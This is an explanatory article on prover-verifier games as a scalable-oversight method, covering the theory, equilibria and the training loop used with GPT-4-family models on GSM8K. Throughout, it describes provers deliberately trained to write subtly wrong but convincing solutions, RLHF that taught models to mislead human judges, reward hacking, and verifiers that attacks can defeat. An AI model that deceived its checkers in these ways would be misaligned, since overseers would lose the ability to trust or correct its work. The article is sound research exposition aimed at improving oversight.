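# Prover-verifier games for overseeing language models and comparing their outputs

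## The problem of checking a stronger model, and the idea of the game

A prover-verifier game trains two AI models together, one to write answers and the other to check them. The stronger model, the prover, writes solutions to problems, some correct and some deliberately wrong. The weaker model, the verifier, reads each solution and judges whether its answer is right. Researchers hope to get a verifier that is hard to fool and a prover whose honest work is easy to check, for people as well as for small models. Anil, Zhang and colleagues introduced the game in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021) and tried it with neural networks on two algorithmic tasks. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI applied it to large language models in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024).

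### Why checking fails

Developers steer language models largely by judging what the models write, so the steering is only as good as the judge. A judge may lack the skill or the time to review a model's work. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) uses the case of "vibe coding", where a user describes a program in ordinary language and the model writes all of it. Such a user doesn't have the expertise to review a large body of code. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) points out that an AI agent can act faster than a person can review its work.

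Training can also make mistakes harder to see. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained two small models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method that rewards a model for answers people would approve of. They then gave people three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage and ten minutes to judge a computer program. The training barely changed how often the models were right, but people judged the output less accurately after it. Their error rate on programs rose from 31.3% to 45.7%, and in one version of the reading task they accepted 65.1% of the wrong answers, up from 41.0%.

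The programming figure needs a caveat. In a pilot, Wen and colleagues noticed that people check a program by running a few easy tests, so during training they rewarded the model only for passing the two easiest tests. The model predictably learned to write programs that pass easy tests. But the same thing happened in the reading task, where the reward came from a model of real people's judgements.

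Those models are small and old by now, but people still have trouble checking AI output. *EduPanel* (2026) describes an AI judge that rates teaching videos. When researchers planted errors in its ratings, experts reviewing them caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings.

The general name for this problem is scalable oversight. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) define it as the problem of supervising systems that may be better than we are at most of the skills a task needs. Supervision here means labels, reward signals, critiques or anything else a developer can use to correct a model. Bowman and colleagues expect a solution to involve getting "trustworthy information from untrustworthy models".

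Bowman and colleagues use an experimental design called sandwiching to test oversight methods before the systems they are meant for exist. Researchers pick a task where the model does better than an ordinary person but worse than an expert. Ordinary people then try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and experts grade the result at the end. In their trial, which used an answer key in place of the experts, people who could chat with a model beat the model alone by about 10 percentage points and their own unaided scores by up to 36. The trial was small, with five people on each of two tasks, and the researchers left out one person from each group who had done far better than the rest without help.

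Methods of this kind are still used mostly in research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that there has been progress in limited settings, but no documented case of a leading AI company using such a protocol in production.

### A sum with two solutions

Many of these methods rest on a hunch that recognising a good answer is easier than producing one. A school problem shows the appeal of this hunch and where it can go wrong. It comes from OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), the company's account of the experiment by Kirchner and colleagues. Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Aliya is 3. How old is the father?

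An honest solution goes: Shawna is 3 × 3 = 9, so her father is 5 × 9 = 45.

OpenAI also published two wrong solutions that the same prover wrote when it was told to mislead. The earlier one finds Shawna's age correctly but then writes 5 × 9 = 36, an error that anyone who redoes the multiplication will catch. The later one restates both facts about the ages correctly, then gives Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 5 × 15 = 75. Both multiplications are right, but the solution multiplies by 5 instead of 3 to get Shawna's age, so a checker who only redoes the arithmetic will miss the error.

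A reader can solve this problem directly and ignore the argument. The game is meant for problems the checker can't solve, where it has to rely on the written solution alone.

In the game, one prover model plays two roles, helpful and deceptive (the papers call the second "sneaky"). It earns reward in the helpful role for correct answers that convince the verifier, and in the deceptive role for wrong answers that convince it. The verifier trains on solutions from both roles. Once it has seen enough solutions like the one ending in 75, it should start to check whether each number matches the wording of the problem. The helpful prover earns the most reward by writing solutions that make this check easy.

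### Where the idea comes from

The words "prover" and "verifier" come from the theory of computation. In *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985) asked what a proof looks like if the reader can ask questions. Explaining a proof in class is easier than writing it in a book, because the lecturer can wait for questions instead of answering every possible one in advance. In their model, the prover has unlimited computing power, while the verifier can do only a modest amount of computation. The verifier doesn't have to trust the prover, only its own coin tosses.

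Their first example shows how a coin toss can stand in for trust. It concerns the remainders that square numbers leave, and division by 7 will do for an illustration. Leaving out multiples of 7, squares leave only the remainders 1, 2 and 4. Suppose the prover claims that no square leaves remainder 3. The test goes like this:

1. The verifier secretly picks a number, say 2, squares it to get 4, and tosses a coin.
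2. On heads, it sends the prover the 4. On tails, it multiplies by 3 first, gets 12, and sends the remainder, 5.
3. The prover has to name the result of the toss.

The claim is true, so multiplying by 3 always turns a square's remainder into one that no square leaves. A prover that can tell the two kinds apart will name the toss correctly every time. If the prover had made the same claim about 2, it would be false, because 3 × 3 = 9 leaves remainder 2. The verifier would then send either 4 or the remainder of 2 × 4 = 8, which is 1. Both are remainders of squares, and over the verifier's random choices, heads and tails produce exactly the same mix of messages. The prover can only guess, and its chance of guessing ten tosses in a row correctly is 1 in 1,024.

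With 7, the verifier could check every case. With an enormous number whose factors the verifier doesn't know, Goldwasser and colleagues knew of no efficient way for the verifier to settle the question alone, but the coin test still takes the verifier very little computation.

The test has the two properties that define an interactive proof. *Completeness* means that when a claim is true, an honest prover can get the verifier to accept it. *Soundness* means that when a claim is false, no prover strategy can get the verifier to accept it, except with some tiny probability. Both are needed, because a verifier could be sound by rejecting every claim or complete by accepting every claim.

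Anil and colleagues kept this division of labour but made both parties neural networks that learn their strategies. Kirchner and colleagues then adapted the two properties, completeness and soundness, to written solutions. Their version of completeness also requires the helpful prover's answers to be correct. Their version of soundness covers only deceptive provers from the same family of models as the helpful one, because they argue that a user needs protection only from the kind of model that is answering. They call the combination checkability. Their underlying goal is legibility, a looser quality that describes how reliably a person or a weaker model can tell whether a written solution is right.

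The 1 in 1,024 figure above follows from arithmetic and holds against any prover. A neural network that has learned to spot bad solutions has no such guarantee, so Kirchner and colleagues settle for approximate versions of both properties, which they test by attacking the verifier and seeing how long it withstands the attacks. Human verifiers add a further difficulty. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, observe that the classical theory assumes a verifier that carries out every check perfectly, whereas a person can be given exactly the right check and still get it wrong.

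A solution can also be checkable without showing how the prover reached its answer. Zhang and colleagues stress that a model's explanation can differ from the process that produced the answer. The verifier's task is to decide whether the written solution is correct.

### Scores, labels and comparisons

The prover learns by reinforcement learning. It writes many solutions, each receives a number as its reward, and training makes solutions with high rewards more likely. For many tasks nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so developers who use RLHF train a model to supply the reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps: train a model that can follow instructions, collect people's preferences and train a second model (a reward model) to predict them, then optimise the first model against the second one's scores. In the prover-verifier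 game, the verifier supplies the score, which Kirchner and colleagues call the convincingness score. It is higher when the verifier rates a solution as more likely to be correct.

A learned score only approximates what the developers want, and hard optimisation finds outputs that score well without meeting that aim, which is called reward hacking. In a well-known case cited by Wen and colleagues, a boat in a video game learned to circle and hit the same target repeatedly because this earned points. A prover rewarded only by the verifier's score would be liable to do the same, finding outputs that the verifier wrongly scores highly and producing more of them.

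The game's defence is the ground-truth label, the known right answer to each training problem. In the problem about Shawna's father the label is 45, so a convincing solution that ends in 75 gets the deceptive prover a high reward and the helpful prover a low one. The label also corrects the verifier if it accepted the solution. Needing labels is awkward, because scalable oversight is meant to supervise models on questions whose answers nobody knows. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that habits learned on problems with known answers might carry over to problems without them, but they did not test whether they do.

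One piece of mathematics comes up throughout the subject. The Bradley-Terry model turns two scores into the chance that one item beats the other. If A has score $s_A$ and B has score $s_B$, then

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in scores. If the verifier gives the honest solution a score of 2 and the one ending in 75 a score of 1, the difference is 1, and the predicted chance that the honest solution wins is about 73%. Scores of 12 and 11 would also give 73%, because the chance depends only on the difference. With equal scores it is 50%, and with a difference of 3 it is about 95%.

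Training a reward model usually means applying this formula in reverse, starting from pairs whose winner is known and adjusting the scores to make those results more probable. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) adds that the adjustment for each pair is proportional to the probability still assigned to the wrong result. A pair with a gap of 1, where that probability is 27%, therefore gets more than five times the adjustment of a pair with a gap of 3, where it is 5%. Kirchner and colleagues train their verifier this way, using a correct solution as the winner and an incorrect one as the loser. In the game, however, the verifier still judges one solution at a time, whereas in pairwise comparison the judge sees two candidates and says which is better.

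### Debate, consultancy and the game

Two related schemes also have a weaker judge evaluate a stronger model's arguments. In *debate*, two models argue for opposing answers, so one would defend 45 and the other 75. In *consultancy*, a single model argues for an answer the experimenters assign it, whether right or wrong, and the judge can question the model.

Zhang and colleagues report that in earlier experiments, both human and AI judges were less accurate under consultancy than under debate when the consultant had the wrong answer half the time. Where the consultants were people, many of the errors arose because the consultant withheld relevant evidence that an opponent would have had every reason to bring up. But the evidence for debate is also mixed. Kirchner and colleagues cite an experiment by Parrish and colleagues in which debates between people did not make time-limited judges more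 accurate, and *Trustworthy Agentic AI* describes the evidence for debate as still mainly theoretical, with little testing at scale.

Kirchner and colleagues consider their game closer to consultancy than to debate, because the verifier never sees the two sides together. They also point out that the judge has a different disadvantage. Most of the experiments on debate and consultancy used questions about a story, where the debaters could quote from the text and the judge depended on those quotations. In the prover-verifier game, the verifier sees everything the prover sees but is less capable.

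The game differs most from debate and consultancy in that it trains the judge. A debate or consultancy can use a judge who stays the same throughout, often a person. In the game, the verifier trains on wrong solutions from provers rewarded for fooling it. According to OpenAI, the deceptive prover easily finds convincing wrong solutions at first. The verifier's next batch of training examples then includes those solutions, so the trick stops working and the prover has to look for another.

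People can't check thousands of examples like that every time the prover changes, so Kirchner and colleagues use the small verifier as a stand-in for a human checker. They had to test separately, with human checkers, whether solutions that a small model can check are also easier for people to check.

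## The rules of the game and what its equilibria guarantee

Anil and colleagues built the first prover-verifier game around a decision problem, which is a question with a yes-or-no answer. Both players see the same input. For example, they might see a picture and have to decide whether it contains a blue plus sign. The prover sends the verifier a single message. The verifier can't ask the prover anything, and the game ends when it gives a probability that the answer is yes.

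The prover argues for yes whatever the truth is, so a convincing message helps the verifier if the picture contains a blue plus, and otherwise the prover tries to mislead it. The later language-model version has separate helpful and deceptive roles, but here the role depends on the input.

Write $x$ for the input, $z$ for the message and $y$ for the true answer, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Each player tries to make its own loss small, on average over the inputs:

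$$L_{\text{verifier}} = -\log p(y \mid x, z) \qquad\qquad L_{\text{prover}} = -\log p(1 \mid x, z)$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the verifier gives to an answer. The verifier's loss is high when it gives the true answer a low probability, and the prover's loss is high when the verifier gives "yes" a low probability. With logarithms to base 2, the loss is 0 at a probability of 100%, 1 at 50%, 2 at 25%, and infinite at 0%. If the picture has no blue plus but the prover gets the verifier to give "yes" a probability of 75%, the prover's loss is about 0.4 and the verifier's is 2.

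Anil and colleagues want training to produce a verifier that is both complete and sound. Their definition of soundness is stricter than the classical one because it allows no chance of accepting a false claim.

### Who commits first

Whether the game leads to such a verifier depends on the order in which the players commit to their strategies. A strategy is a complete rule for handling every possible input, which for a neural network means its weights. When the players commit at the same time, the game can settle at a *Nash equilibrium*, where neither player can do better by changing its strategy alone. When one player commits first, the game can settle at a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, where this leader chooses its strategy knowing that the follower will see it and play its best response.

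Anil and colleagues use a small problem to show how much the order of play matters. The input is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the correct answer is the input itself, but the verifier sees only the prover's message. The prover can either *reveal* the input by sending it as the message or send a *blank*, which is always 2. The verifier can answer yes only to the message 1, always answer no, always answer yes, or mix these three strategies in any proportions.

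When the prover commits first, its best choice is to send blanks rather than reveal the input. If it revealed the input, the verifier's best response would be to say "yes" only to a 1. The verifier would then always be right, but the prover's loss would be infinite because the verifier would give "yes" a probability of zero on the input 0. If the prover sends blanks, the verifier gets no information about the input and can do no better than 50%, so the prover's loss is only 1. Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood-the-zone", after the media tactic of putting out so much rubbish that people give up on finding the truth.

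Now let the verifier commit first, to saying yes only to a 1. On the input 1, the prover wins by revealing and loses by sending a blank. On the input 0 it loses either way. Revealing is therefore at least as good on both inputs, and the verifier ends up with no loss at all. (The prover's average loss is infinite under both strategies, so strictly speaking they tie. The tie goes away if the verifier keeps a little doubt. With 1% for yes on a 0 or a blank and 99% on a 1, revealing costs the prover about 3.3 and sending blanks about 6.6.)

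If the prover and verifier commit to their strategies at the same time, the good outcome is still an equilibrium, but so is a bad one in which the prover sends blank messages and the verifier answers 50% to everything. Neither gains by changing strategy alone, because the verifier would ignore anything the prover revealed, and blank messages give the verifier nothing to use.

Anil and colleagues consider eight versions of the game, because it also matters when the players learn which input they face. A verifier that sees the input before it commits to a strategy can choose "always yes" or "always no" to suit that input, so it never needs a way to check anything.

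| Who commits first | Is a complete and sound protocol an equilibrium? | Is every equilibrium complete and sound? | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prover | No | No | The prover sends nothing useful |
| Verifier | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Both at once | Yes | No | The verifier may ignore the prover |
| Any order, if the verifier already knows the input | No | No | The verifier fits its rule to one input |

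Ordinary gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that trains neural networks, provably finds the good protocol in a slightly larger version of the toy problem when both players learn at once. The proof assumes that the verifier learns much faster than the prover. When the prover learns as the leader, gradient descent trains it to send blanks.

The toy problem is easier for the verifier than it looks, though, because the prover can't send a 1 when the input is 0. It can withhold the truth but has no way to fake it. Anil and colleagues deliberately included this restriction as a stand-in for their general theorems' assumption that at least one available verifier is already complete and sound. Given that assumption, the result for a leading verifier is easy to see, because any verifier that makes errors has some loss and could eliminate it by switching to the errorless one.

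### Finding the plus sign

In FindThePlus, the main experiment of Anil and colleagues, each picture is 10 × 10 pixels and contains one 3 × 3 plus sign, either red or blue. The prover sees the whole picture and always tries to convince the verifier that the plus is blue. The verifier can look at only a few patches, and its only guide to where to look is the prover's message, a string of 32 numbers with no agreed meaning.

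Computing the best reply to every possible verifier would take too long, so Anil and colleagues trained the two networks in alternation and looked for a Nash equilibrium. This brings back the risk that the verifier will ignore the prover. To avoid it, they first trained the prover alone to recognise the colour of the plus, to about 80% accuracy, so that its early messages would contain useful information.

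The verifier's accuracy during training is a poor measure of success, because the verifier might be relying on a "tell", a quirk in the prover's messages that happens to correlate with the true answer. Anil and colleagues therefore froze the verifier and attacked it in two ways. They kept training the prover against it, and they also bypassed the prover and adjusted the 32 numbers directly for each picture to get the strongest possible yes. The first attack corresponds to the version of the game in which the verifier commits first and the prover chooses its strategy before seeing the picture. The second corresponds to the version in which the verifier still commits first but the prover chooses after seeing the picture.

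The frozen verifier still accepted every picture with a blue plus. It rejected every picture with a red plus against the retrained prover, and 99% of them against the directly optimised messages. Anil and colleagues also trained a second verifier with a fully cooperative prover, one that always argued for the true answer. That verifier accepted everything under both attacks, probably because a cooperative prover can send the answer in code, so the verifier never has to look at the picture. Any later prover can then send the code for "blue".

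These scores fit the definition of specificity, the share of false claims rejected, which is what Anil and colleagues call them in their caption. They label the column "precision", the share of yes verdicts that are right, but the scores can't be precision, because a verifier that accepts everything has a precision of 50% when there are equal numbers of red and blue pictures.

After training with the game, the prover sent the location of the blue plus when the picture had one. When it didn't, the prover sent the location of the patch that looked most like one, and the verifier rejected it. The theory predicts this behaviour, but the result comes from the best of four training runs, at the best point in a run where the verifier's performance kept fluctuating. It shows that the game can produce a robust verifier, but is little evidence of how often it will. The task also allows a perfect check,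 since a patch either contains a blue plus or doesn't.

### The version for language models

A maths problem has many possible answers, so "always argue for yes" no longer makes sense. Kirchner and colleagues let the prover choose its answer and tell it which role to play. Write $h(x)$ for the solution that the helpful prover gives to problem $x$, and $d(x)$ for the deceptive prover's. The verifier gives a solution $z$ a convincingness score $v(x,z)$ between 0 and 1. Let $c(x,z)$ be 1 if the final answer matches the ground-truth label and 0 if it doesn't. Checkability then has two parts:

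- *Completeness*: for every problem $x$, $c(x,h(x)) = 1$ and $v(x,h(x)) = 1$.
- *Soundness*: for every problem $x$ and every prover $\pi'$ in the class $\mathcal{H}$ under consideration, if $c(x,\pi'(x)) = 0$ then $v(x,\pi'(x)) = 0$.

Only the final answer counts towards $c$. A solution that stumbles on the right number through bad reasoning is "correct" under this definition.

The verifier's payoff is the negative of its average error on an equal mixture of helpful and deceptive solutions:

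$$R_V = -\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\ell(v(x,h(x)),\,c(x,h(x)))\big] - \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\ell(v(x,d(x)),\,c(x,d(x)))\big]$$

The loss $\ell$ is zero when the score equals $c$ and positive otherwise. The two prover roles share one payoff:

$$R_P = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[r(v(x,h(x)),\,c(x,h(x)))\big] + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[r(v(x,d(x)),\,1-c(x,d(x)))\big]$$

The second number inside $r$, call it $q$, records whether the prover did the job it was given. It is 1 for a right answer from the helpful prover or a wrong answer from the deceptive one, and 0 otherwise. The reward has to meet two conditions:

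1. Doing the job always beats not doing it, whatever the scores: $r(v_1,1) > r(v_2,0)$ for all $v_1$ and $v_2$.
2. Among solutions that do the job, a higher score earns more: $r(v_1,1) > r(v_2,1)$ whenever $v_1 > v_2$.

A simple reward that satisfies both is $1+v$ for doing the job and 0 for failing to. Take the problem about Shawna's father, where the right answer is 45. If the verifier gives the subtle wrong solution ending in 75 a score of 0.9, the deceptive prover earns 1.9 for it. The clumsy one with 5 × 9 = 36 might score 0.1 and earn 1.1. An honest 45 would earn the deceptive prover nothing, however convincing it was. (The rewards that Kirchner and colleagues used in actual training depart from these conditions in places.)

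Their Theorem 1 links the game to checkability. Let $\mathcal{H}$ contain every deterministic prover, meaning every rule that assigns one solution to each problem. Then a verifier and a helpful prover are complete and sound exactly when they form part of a Stackelberg equilibrium with the verifier as leader.

One direction of the proof starts from a verifier and helpful prover that are already complete and sound, and shows that no player can gain by changing strategy. The helpful prover is always right and gets the top score. Every wrong solution scores 0, so the deceptive prover can't gain by switching to a different wrong solution, and a right one would earn it even less. The verifier's loss is zero, so it can't improve either.

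For the other direction, start from an equilibrium and suppose that the verifier's loss there is zero.

1. If the helpful prover got some problem wrong, it could switch to a right solution for that problem and earn more, by the first condition. At an equilibrium it can't earn more, so it must be right on every problem.
2. With zero loss, the verifier must be scoring all those right solutions 1. That gives completeness.
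3. Now suppose some wrong solution to some problem had a score above 0. The deceptive prover isn't using it, because zero loss means that any wrong solution it does use scores 0. By switching to the higher-scoring one it would earn more, so again this can't be an equilibrium. That gives soundness.

### The verifier that makes no errors

The second half of this proof assumes that the verifier's loss is zero. Kirchner and colleagues don't derive this, and their appendix introduces it with "We already know". A leading verifier will pick the best strategy available to it, but that strategy has zero loss only if some available verifier makes no errors against provers that respond as well as they can. The assumption is easier to see in a later version of the proof. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) changes the game so that the prover rewrites another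 model's solution, and justifies the same step by pointing to a verifier with no loss, "namely, a perfect classifier".

The theorem is valid, but it puts no limit on what the verifier can compute, even though the game is only needed because the verifier is weak. A verifier that knew every right answer could ignore the reasoning and check only the last line. The helpful prover could then write a page of gibberish followed by the right answer. This pair is complete and sound, and it is an equilibrium, so the theorem doesn't guarantee legible solutions even when all its assumptions hold. Any pressure towards clear writing has to come from the verifier's limits.

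Suppose every problem has one right solution and one wrong one, each a single short line, and the verifier can't tell them apart, so it has to give both the same score. The helpful prover sends the right one, the deceptive prover sends the wrong one, and under the usual logarithmic loss the verifier's best choice is to score both 0.5. No player can do better, so this is an equilibrium with the verifier leading, but it is neither complete nor sound.

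If each problem also has a second correct solution, longer and written out step by step, which the verifier can distinguish from any wrong solution, the verifier can commit to scoring the long solution 1 and everything else 0. The helpful prover's terse solution then scores 0, so the prover switches to the long one, and the verifier's loss drops to zero. The verifier now rejects all terse solutions, but it is no better at judging them than before.

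On the most hopeful reading of the theory, a verifier can be errorless without being able to solve the problems itself. It has to reject every wrong solution and accept the correct one that the helpful prover writes, but it may reject other correct ones. Some hard problems have checks like that. Anil and colleagues mention subset sum, the problem of whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total. Finding the right numbers can take an enormous search, but checking a proposed set only requires adding it up. Nobody knows of a check nearly as good for a legal opinion or a business plan.

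Even where an errorless verifier exists, learning it from examples can be slow. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) compares two kinds of learner that pick from a finite set of candidate verifiers, one of which is right. If a learner may both accept wrong solutions and reject good ones, the number of mistakes it has to make grows only with the logarithm of the size of the set. If it must never accept a wrong solution, then for some sets it can be forced to reject good solutions once for every candidate but one. With 1,024 candidates, the first learner would make about 10 mistakes and the second could make 1,023.

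*Trust but Verify* (2026) offers some evidence about what happens when the subject is too hard for the verifier. One language model questions another and then accepts or rejects its answer, without training for either. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, the verdicts were close to chance, and accepted answers were hardly more accurate than rejected ones. Training with the game might have improved that verifier, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it, because it covers only cases where an errorless verifier exists.

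### Limited provers and imperfect responses

The theorem also assumes that the provers can write any solution. In the last step of the proof, the deceptive prover switches to a better solution on one problem and keeps all its other solutions the same. A language model can't do this reliably, since a change to its weights affects many problems at once. It may also fail to find the better solution. The game can then stay at an equilibrium even though the verifier has a flaw that no current prover exploits. Completeness has a similar gap, because it requires the helpful prover to be right on every problem, including those beyond its ability.

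Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that language models are probabilistic and make up only a subset of all possible provers, and that training neural networks is not guaranteed to find a Stackelberg equilibrium efficiently. They aim for an approximate, local equilibrium.

An approximate equilibrium guarantees much less than an exact one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), a theoretical study of a related scheme, uses approximate equilibria, in which each player's strategy only has to come within a small margin of the best it could do. In the game with the $1+v$ reward, suppose that on one problem in a hundred there is a wrong solution that the verifier would score 1, but the deceptive prover misses it and writes one that scores 0. Finding all of those solutions would raise the provers' shared payoff by only 0.005. Training could reasonably stop there, even though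 anyone could still fool the verifier completely on 1% of problems.

Averages hide this kind of failure in another way. A verifier might recognise 99 of the 100 wrong solutions to each problem but be unable to tell the last one from the only right solution. Tested on wrong solutions picked at random, it catches 99% of them. But a deceptive prover that plays its best response will always send the last one, so the verifier can only guess.

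Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, find that even in Anil and colleagues' original game, the match between equilibria and good protocols depends on the verifier never accepting a false claim. Classical interactive proofs get much of their power from allowing a small chance of that error. Their counterexample is a protocol that accepts every true claim and accepts any false one with probability at most 5/8. This counts as a valid proof system, since repeating the protocol would shrink the error. But it isn't an equilibrium, because the prover can change its messages and raise its chance of passing off one particular false claim from 3/8 to 5/8. Hammond and Adam-Day recover the match for approximate equilibria by scoring players on their worst case instead of their average and letting them exchange more messages.

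The first half of the proof still holds with a weak verifier. If training reaches a complete and sound pair, neither player has a reason to leave it. A helpful prover that can write two correct solutions also still earns more from the one the verifier finds more convincing, but whether that solution is also the clearer one depends on the verifier.

A numerical guarantee can also survive if someone can limit the verifier's errors beforehand. Zhang and colleagues prove that a person who makes mistakes can still keep the chance of accepting a false claim below a chosen level, against any prover, provided that each check has a known limit on how often it lets a false claim through and on how often the person gets it wrong. One of their examples is a conference schedule that must meet 20 requirements. If the organiser checks one requirement at random, a schedule with a conflict will fail at least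 1 time in 20, and the prover cannot lower that rate. A neural network that scores written solutions has no such known limit on its errors.

That leaves testing as the way to evaluate a trained verifier. Following the order of play, a tester fixes the verifier first, then trains provers against it and sees whether they can fool it. Kirchner and colleagues rank their verifiers by such attacks, but concede that there is no simple way to check a verifier against every deceptive prover in the model family. A verifier that survives has therefore been shown to resist only the attacks they tried, for as long as they ran them.

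## The training loop for language models

In the theorem, the verifier commits first. Kirchner and colleagues approximated this order by training the models in turns. They trained a verifier and froze it, trained the provers against it, often for thousands of steps, and then trained a new verifier on what those provers had learned to write. Anil and colleagues switched between the models much more often. In their toy problem, they updated the verifier five times for each prover update.

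### Problems, models and roles

The problems come from GSM8K, a collection of 8,500 school maths word problems that OpenAI introduced in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. In that paper, OpenAI's researchers also trained verifiers and used them to pick the best of many candidate solutions.

Kirchner and colleagues added 100,000 problems generated with ChatGPT so that a shortage of data wouldn't limit training. Most of the training problems are therefore synthetic, and some of their labels may be wrong. A program compares each final answer with the label, so where the label is wrong, the loop rewards the deceptive prover for giving the true answer and penalises the helpful prover for giving it. In a preliminary check, verifiers trained on synthetic problems did about as well as verifiers trained on real ones.

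They then split the problems at random into two halves, one for training the prover and one for training the verifier. Without the split, the verifier could memorise the answers to the same problems on which the provers are later trained to fool it. It would then catch wrong answers without using the solutions, and the provers would not learn to make their reasoning easy to check.

The prover and verifier both belong to the GPT-4 family. According to OpenAI, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute, though the researchers also tried other sizes. Before the game starts, both models get a little extra training on mathematical text, including derivations written by people. The prover therefore begins with a readable style and some skill at these problems.

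Only the prompt determines the prover's role. Both versions include instructions to write a detailed solution that explains every step. The deceptive version adds a passage headed "DISHONEST MODE ACTIVATED", with instructions to include a subtle flaw that changes the answer, supposedly as a study aid. The passage also includes a warning that the prover will get negative feedback if the flaw is too obvious or the answer stays the same. Both roles use the same weights, so training the model in one role also changes its behavior in the other.

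It can be hard to make a capable model convincingly wrong. Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, point out that sound reasoning tends to lead a model to the right answer, while crude logical errors are easy to detect. Kim and Lee, who reproduced the game with openly available models, put the right answer in the deceptive prover's prompt so that it could avoid giving it. This was one of two changes they made because training was otherwise too slow.

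### One round

A training round goes like this:

1. Provers from earlier rounds write solutions to the problems in the verifier's half. The researchers keep equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from each prover.
2. A new verifier trains on these solutions. It starts from the same initial weights in every round.
3. The researchers freeze the verifier and train a new prover, which also starts from its initial weights. It writes batches of solutions to the problems in its own half, each time in a role picked at random, and reinforcement learning makes the highly rewarded solutions more likely.
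4. The round ends when the deceptive prover's wrong solutions score as well as the helpful prover's right ones. The new prover then supplies some of the training data for the next verifier.

At the start there are no earlier provers, so the initial model writes the solutions. Its prompt contains two worked examples. The wrong solutions at this stage are ordinary mistakes, since training has not yet rewarded the model for deceiving anyone.

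No weights carry over between rounds. A new verifier can learn to catch an old trick only if its training data contain examples of it, and a new prover may well learn the same trick again. Each verifier therefore trains on solutions from all the earlier provers, not just the latest one, with an equal share from each earlier round. The number of solutions per problem and the amount of training stay the same, so a later verifier trains on a wider variety of solutions but no more of them. If it is harder to fool than its predecessors, the cause must be the data or chance, because nothing else has changed.

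Work by Di and colleagues illustrates why it isn't enough to train a verifier on ordinary mistakes. They trained a scoring model on right and wrong solutions sampled in the usual way, and it ranked the right one higher in 98.89% of 14,181 pairs. Then they trained another model to write wrong solutions that would score well. In the example they print, the new model's wrong solution scores 3.34, a correct solution to the same problem scores 3.21, and an easily detected mistake scores −3.13. They didn't retrain the scoring model, because they wanted the wrong solutions as training data for other models. In the prover-verifier game, the next verifier would be trained on such solutions.

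The right mixture of old and new solutions has to be found by trial and error. Kirchner and colleagues tuned it for the verifier a thousandth of the prover's size, checking whether robustness rose from round to round, and then used the same mixture for the other sizes. Any rise in robustness at the tuned size is therefore partly a result of how they chose the mixture. In their variant of the game, Kim and Lee give each round twice the weight of the one before. With four rounds in the pool, the newest makes up 53% of the mixture and the oldest 7%, so the verifier trains much more against current tricks than against old ones.

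### The comparison loss

In training, Kirchner and colleagues replace the theory's score between 0 and 1 with any real number, written $V(x,z)$ with a capital letter, and train the verifier on pairs of solutions to the same problem. With $c$ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the verifier minimises

$$L_V = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{z_1,z_2}\big[-\log \sigma\big(s\,(V(x,z_1)-V(x,z_2))\big)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[V(x,z)^2\big]\Big]$$

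where $s = \operatorname{sign}(c(x,z_1)-c(x,z_2))$ and $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model.

The factor $s$ is 1 if only $z_1$ is correct and −1 if only $z_2$ is correct, so multiplying by it makes the quantity inside $\sigma$ the correct solution's score minus the incorrect one's. If both solutions are correct, or both incorrect, $s$ is 0 and the term is a constant, so comparing them gives the verifier no training signal. This happens for about half of all random pairs from a balanced pool.

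Applying $\sigma$ to the gap gives the predicted chance that the right solution wins, and the loss is the negative logarithm of this chance. In the earlier example, the right solution scored 2 and the wrong one 1, so the chance was 73% and the loss is 0.31 (with natural logarithms). If the two scores are swapped, the chance drops to 27% and the loss rises to 1.31.

Kirchner and colleagues' printed formula has no minus sign before the logarithm. Taken literally, it would train the verifier to rank wrong solutions above right ones, since swapping the scores would lower the value from −0.31 to −1.31. This is surely a misprint. They describe the term as maximising the likelihood of the correct ranking, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the OpenAI paper they cite as their model for the term, includes the minus sign, as does Lambert's sample code.

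The last term, with its small weight $\lambda$, is a regulariser, a penalty that keeps the scores under control. Without it, the verifier could add a different constant to the scores for each problem without changing the loss, because the comparison depends only on differences between scores. *Poolwise* (2026) proves that such constants also leave every ranking within a problem unchanged.

To see what the regulariser does, take one right and one wrong solution with average score $m$ and a gap of $g$ between them. The average of their squared scores is

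$$m^2 + \frac{g^2}{4}$$

This is 132.5 for scores of 12 and 11, 2.5 for 2 and 1, and 0.25 for 0.5 and −0.5. The comparison loss is the same for all three, so training favours the last pair, which is centred on zero.

The $g^2/4$ part of the penalty also limits how wide the gap grows. The comparison loss alone keeps falling as the gap grows, so the verifier could go on inflating its scores forever. With the penalty, widening the gap past a certain point adds more to the penalty than it takes off the comparison loss. If $\lambda$ were 0.01, for instance, the best gap for a pair that the verifier can always tell apart would be about 3.9, with scores near 1.96 and −1.96.

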